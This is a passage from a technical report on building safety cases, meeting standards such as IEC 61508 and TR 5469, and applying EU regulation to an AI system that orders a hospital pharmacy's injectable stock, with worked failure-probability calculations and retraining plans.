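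A hospital could use pharmacists' knowledge without letting them weaken the guarantee. A pharmacist who expects a busy month could raise the checker's demand limit from 70 to 90 vials. This would raise the required total from 140 to 180, so the extra vials would have to fit in the store and not expire. Lowering the total below 140 could require a second pharmacist's signature and a written reason. During a national shortage, the hospital might also require a second signature for large increases, to protect other hospitals' supply.

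## Standards, regulation and the safety case

A verified network, a calibrated forecast and a runtime checker may not be enough for a hospital to decide whether to let an AI order its medicines. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator, an outside assessor or the hospital's own safety committee then checks the argument for gaps.

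### What a reviewer needs besides a proof

The safety case has to start by defining the use. For the pharmacy, this might be one injectable at one hospital, with overnight delivery from a named wholesaler. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a system that drifted outside its defined use. A European drug company had an AI tool that rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations, and at one site it rated every deviation medium or low, although some should have been high risk. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, so words the tool relied on, such as "sterile", were missing. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable on its own, and the pattern appeared only in a review of several months of results. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone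 uses the tool at a new site.

The next step is a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the system could contribute to harm. The pharmacy's AI could order too little, fail to order at all, confuse two strengths of a drug, or order so much that vials expire or other hospitals go short. A proof about one of these hazards does not protect against the others.

Somebody then has to turn each hazard into a property that a computer can check. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe a sequence that recent AI safety standards recommend. For the pharmacy, it might look like this:

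1. A safety engineer states the requirement: a patient who needs the injectable can get it.
2. A control engineer makes it concrete: each week starts with at least as many vials as the forecast's upper limit on demand.
3. A formal-methods specialist writes the property: for every stock count *s* from 0 to 90 and every limit *u* from 50 to 80, *s* + *q*(*s*, *u*) ≥ *u*, where *q* is the order.

The three specialists use different technical languages, and Fink and colleagues warn that they often misunderstand each other. The specialists may have to repeat the sequence several times.

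The safety case also needs a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the system's launch, and rules on who may change the system after launch and which evidence they must renew when they do.

### The failure-rate bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that electronic systems perform, such as shutting down an overheating reactor. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on the probability that the function fails when needed, if it is needed no more than once a year, and otherwise on the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

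| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures | Drills without a failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 29,956 |

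The average time applies to the hourly rates, and the number of drills to the upper limit on failure when needed.

Hospitals have no general duty to apply these bands to stock ordering, but the bands are useful for comparison. The pharmacy's limit of one stock-out in 100 weeks is about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, six times too high even for SIL 1. Reaching SIL 1 would require a weekly probability below 0.17%. Conformal prediction would need 595 weeks of calibration data for that, which is more than 11 years. A tester who only counted stock-outs would need about 34 years without one. Statistical evidence from a single pharmacy therefore can't realistically support any of the bands for stock-outs.

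However, IEC 61508 sets its bands for equipment failures, and a week of unusually high demand isn't one. The bands fit the fallback rule better. If the AI fails less than once a year, staff can rehearse the failure by switching the AI off in a test copy of the system. A few hundred automated drills could support a SIL 2 failure rate, and about 3,000 could support SIL 3. But the drills have to resemble real failures, such as a power cut that might stop both the AI and the fallback.

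IEC 61508 assigns failure probabilities to hardware, which wears out, but not to programming errors, which are there from the start. For software, it prescribes development methods that become stricter at each safety integrity level (SIL), and the 2010 edition highly recommends formal proof at SIL 4. A proof that the checker never accepts an order that is too small could support that part of the software argument at any level, but the hardware and the stock count would still need separate evidence.

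Model checking put the optimal platelet policy's risk far below the SIL 4 limit, but an assessor could accept that figure only if the evidence for the demand model were equally strong.

### New standards for AI in safety functions

The older standards were not written with machine learning in mind. According to Fink and colleagues, IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, does not consider neural networks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was a first attempt to fill the gap. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect against an AI's mistakes, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

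The pharmacy's checker and fallback are ordinary safety functions that protect against an AI's errors. The ordering network stays outside the safety function as long as only the checker can send orders to the wholesaler. But if the checker takes its minimum order from an AI forecast, the forecast is part of the safety function and needs much stronger evidence than the network that proposes orders.

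A successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as covering the same three uses, alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed in April 2026.

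The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys methods for assessing robustness, and Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove robustness properties. ISO and IEC have also been developing a third part on statistical methods. The series could help the pharmacy show that a small error in the stock count barely changes the order. However, robustness alone is a weak requirement, because a network that orders 40 vials every week regardless of stock also meets it.

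### Rules for making and distributing medicines

Annex 11 of EU good manufacturing practice (GMP) contains the rules for computerised systems. The current version, from 2011, remains in force until a revised one takes effect, according to the software company Scilife. The pharmaceutical engineering association ISPE reports that under the revision, new technology should not raise overall risk, and companies remain accountable for systems that a cloud provider runs.

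A new Annex 22 would cover AI in the manufacture of medicines. Regulators consulted on a draft in 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of 2026, but the annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online. For uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only static models that always give the same output for the same input. A neural network with fixed weights can meet this condition, but a language-model agent can't, and an adaptive conformal margin might not because it changes every week. The EMA has since been reconsidering the exclusion of generative AI. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* describes a workshop planned for June and July 2026 on whether guardrails and other controls could make such models acceptable.

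The draft also has a "no decrease" rule, which requires an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Applying this rule in a hospital would mean first measuring how well the pharmacists do, which is hard when failures are rare. If a pharmacist had three stock-outs in 300 weeks, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. An AI with a true rate of 2% could therefore be better or worse than the pharmacist.

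Under the draft, companies may test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but they then have to train that person and monitor their performance, as they would for any other manual process. They may also have to review every output. For a hospital, this would mean checking how often pharmacists catch bad orders, perhaps by planting a few, instead of just recording that a pharmacist clicked "approve".

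Annex 22 doesn't cover hospital ordering, and the EU's 2013 good distribution practice guidelines usually don't either. The guidelines apply to wholesale distribution, and a hospital pharmacy that buys only for its own patients is not normally a wholesaler. Under the guidelines, a wholesaler must show that a computerised system produces the intended results accurately, consistently and reproducibly before starting to use it. This requirement would apply to an AI that monitors a wholesaler's cold shipments.

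In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs. The guidance excludes AI used for operational efficiency, including resource allocation, unless it affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. An ordering system could affect patient safety, so this exclusion might not apply to it. The guidance still wouldn't cover the pharmacy, because a weekly order isn't evidence for a regulatory decision, but its method is useful. Developers define the question and how the AI will be used, then judge the risk from how much the AI influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. They need more evidence when the risk is higher.

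### Is stock ordering high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act imposes its main safety duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system can become high-risk in two ways.

One way an AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the safety laws in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Those laws include medical device law, but software that only orders stock is not normally a medical device, because it isn't meant to diagnose or treat anyone.

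The other way is through the list of uses in Annex III. This list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but only for digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also includes AI that decides who is eligible for public healthcare and AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency. AI that decides how many vials a pharmacy buys falls under none of these uses.

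*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July. The definition now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or automation, but it includes AI whose failure would endanger health. An ordering system could therefore qualify, since its failure might leave a patient without a drug. That alone wouldn't make it high-risk, because a safety component must also belong to a product or infrastructure on one of the two lists.

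A system that only orders hospital stock is therefore probably not high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

If a related system is high-risk, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk level.

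The rules that apply to a system depend mainly on its purpose:

| What the AI does | Main EU rules | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders stock for a hospital pharmacy | National hospital and pharmacy rules | Probably not |
| Monitors a wholesaler's cold shipments | Good distribution practice | Probably not |
| Checks the quality of a manufactured batch | GMP, including Annex 11 | Probably not |
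| Calculates a patient's dose | Medical device law | Usually, from August 2028 |
| Decides for a public authority which patients are eligible for a drug | Health service law | Probably, from December 2027 |

Adding a feature can move a system from one row to another. If the pharmacy's software began recommending doses to make scarce vials last longer, it could become a medical device. Adding a verified checker could complicate matters further, because the trade association MedTech Europe sees legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules, as the law firm Arnold & Porter reports in its *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

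Since 2016, US law has excluded software for a healthcare facility's administrative support, including inventory management, from the definition of a medical device.

An ordering AI that no regulator has reviewed can affect whether a patient gets a drug. A hospital that wants a safety case may have to require one in its purchasing contract.

### Building the case in stages

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a widely used procedure in 2021, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS. It has six stages, shown here for the pharmacy's forecast:

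1. Define the model's role and the hazards it can contribute to. A forecast that is too low could lead to a stock-out.
2. Set requirements for the model. Its upper limit should cover demand in 99.5% of weeks.
3. Specify and check the data. They should include flu seasons and outbreaks, and correct for patients who left without the drug.
4. Train the model, and record why the developers chose it over the alternatives.
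5. Verify the model with data that played no part in training.
6. Deploy the model, and check that it still meets its requirements within the real ordering system.

Each stage of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) ends with a written argument that links its evidence to a claim. If the evidence is too weak, the team goes back to an earlier stage. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so the hospital needs a wider safety case that also covers the stock count, the fallback and the wholesaler.

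### A safety case for one injectable

The top claim is the pharmacy's original specification: in each week, the probability of a stock-out is at most 1%. Suppose delivery takes one night and every order has to bring the stock up to the forecast's upper limit for the week. The claim then rests on six smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Weekly probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
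| Demand stays within the forecast's upper limit | Conformal prediction with 199 calibration weeks | New forecast errors resemble old ones | 0.50% |
| Every accepted order brings the recorded stock up to that limit | Network verification and a verified checker | The hospital runs the verified version | 0% |
| Expiry during the week doesn't remove vials that patients need | Model checking of the ordering policy | The model of ageing stock is right | 0.05% |
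| The fallback places an order whenever the AI can't | 299 drills without a failure | Real failures resemble the drills and occur in at most 5% of weeks | 0.05% |
| The delivery arrives in full and on time | 1,500 past deliveries without a failure | Future deliveries resemble past ones | 0.20% |
| The recorded vials are on the shelf and usable | The pharmacist's estimate | The estimate is right | 0.10% |

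If all six claims hold, the week starts with enough vials for any demand within the forecast's limit, and demand stays within it. A stock-out therefore requires at least one claim to fail. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

0.50% + 0% + 0.05% + 0.05% + 0.20% + 0.10% = 0.90%.

The sum is valid even if failures tend to happen together, such as when a storm delays the delivery and injures more people. The sum is 0.90%, so the case appears to meet the 1% limit.

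However, the last figure is only an estimate. Suppose the evidence for it is 30 spot checks in which the shelf matched the computer. With 95% confidence, these show only that the record is wrong in at most 9.5% of weeks. Replacing 0.10% with 9.5% raises the total to 10.3%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the assumption about the stock record. Even a perfect forecast would lower the total only to 9.8%, and a better network proof wouldn't lower it at all.

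Thirty checks are too few to show an error rate of 0.10%, though the true rate may well be that low. Staff could check 60 product lines a night, and 50 nights without an error would give them 3,000 checks, enough to support the 0.10% figure if errors are no more common for the injectable than for other products. A simpler remedy is for the pharmacist to count these vials by hand every Sunday, as in the original ordering rule, and enter the count in the system. The count takes a few minutes and, for this drug, may reduce the risk in the safety case more than months of work on the network would.

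The reviewer should also question the forecast's 0.50%, which is an average over all the calibration sets the pharmacy might have collected. With the 199 weeks it did collect, the pharmacy can claim only 1.5% at 95% confidence, and that figure alone is enough to make the safety case fail. Supporting 0.50% at the same confidence would take 598 weeks of data. The pharmacy could instead add a few vials to the forecast's limit, but it would need to assume something about the shape of demand to calculate how much they help.

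A 1% limit over a whole year would be much harder to meet, because it allows only about 0.019% a week, which is less than any non-zero figure in the table.

### From pilots to certificates

None of the best-documented projects in medicine supply has been certified on formal evidence. HASH's study for ARIA describes pilots, and HASH expects early systems to support human decisions before any controller with a proof takes over. The main evidence for Sierra Leone's allocation system is a randomised trial. The platelet policy and the vancomycin controller are research demonstrations. A certified product could still exist, since companies often keep their safety files confidential.

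A narrow function would be a good choice for a first certified product. A checker that enforces minimum orders or blocks unassessed batches has a precise specification, and its proof remains valid when the AI changes. Certifying a whole ordering system would also require evidence about demand, deliveries and stock records, where the pharmacy's safety case was weakest.

### Retraining and plans for change

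Retraining produces a new network, so proofs about the old one no longer apply. The proofs of the checker and the fallback remain valid, but the developers have to repeat the network verification, the model checking and the calibration. For small networks, the verification and model checking can run overnight.

Calibration is harder because it needs data from weeks the new model wasn't trained on. If the developers set aside the latest 199 weeks, the newest week in the training data is almost four years old. They could instead set aside weeks chosen at random, which would let the model learn from recent demand. But the guarantee would then rely on the coming week resembling the whole period, including its oldest years.

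Repeated retraining also weakens statistical tests. Suppose each unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the developers try 14 unsafe models, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. They can prevent this by using a stricter test for each new attempt or by limiting the number of attempts. Sound formal verification doesn't have this problem, because a network that violates the property will never pass.

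Requiring a full new review after each retraining would discourage hospitals from updating a model even when demand has changed. For AI in medical devices, the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not trigger a new assessment if the provider specified them at the initial one.

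A hospital could write the same kind of plan into its contract with the supplier. For the pharmacy, the plan might allow retraining every quarter with the same inputs and network design, provided that:

- the verifier proves all the original limits again;
- new calibration supports the 0.50% figure for the forecast;
- model checking still puts the expiry risk at or below 0.05%;
- the new network's orders never differ from the old one's by more than 5 vials without a pharmacist's review;
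- the hospital can restore the old version within an hour.

Adding another drug, changing the wholesaler or letting the AI alter the checker's limits would fall outside the plan and need a new review. Moving the system to another hospital would too, even if its network stayed the same.

The plan must also cover the case where no new model passes. Keeping the old network is reasonable if monitoring shows its assumptions still hold. If demand has shifted, the old network may be the more dangerous choice, and the fallback's demand limit may also be out of date. The pharmacist would then have to set a new limit and place orders by hand until the developers had collected enough new data.
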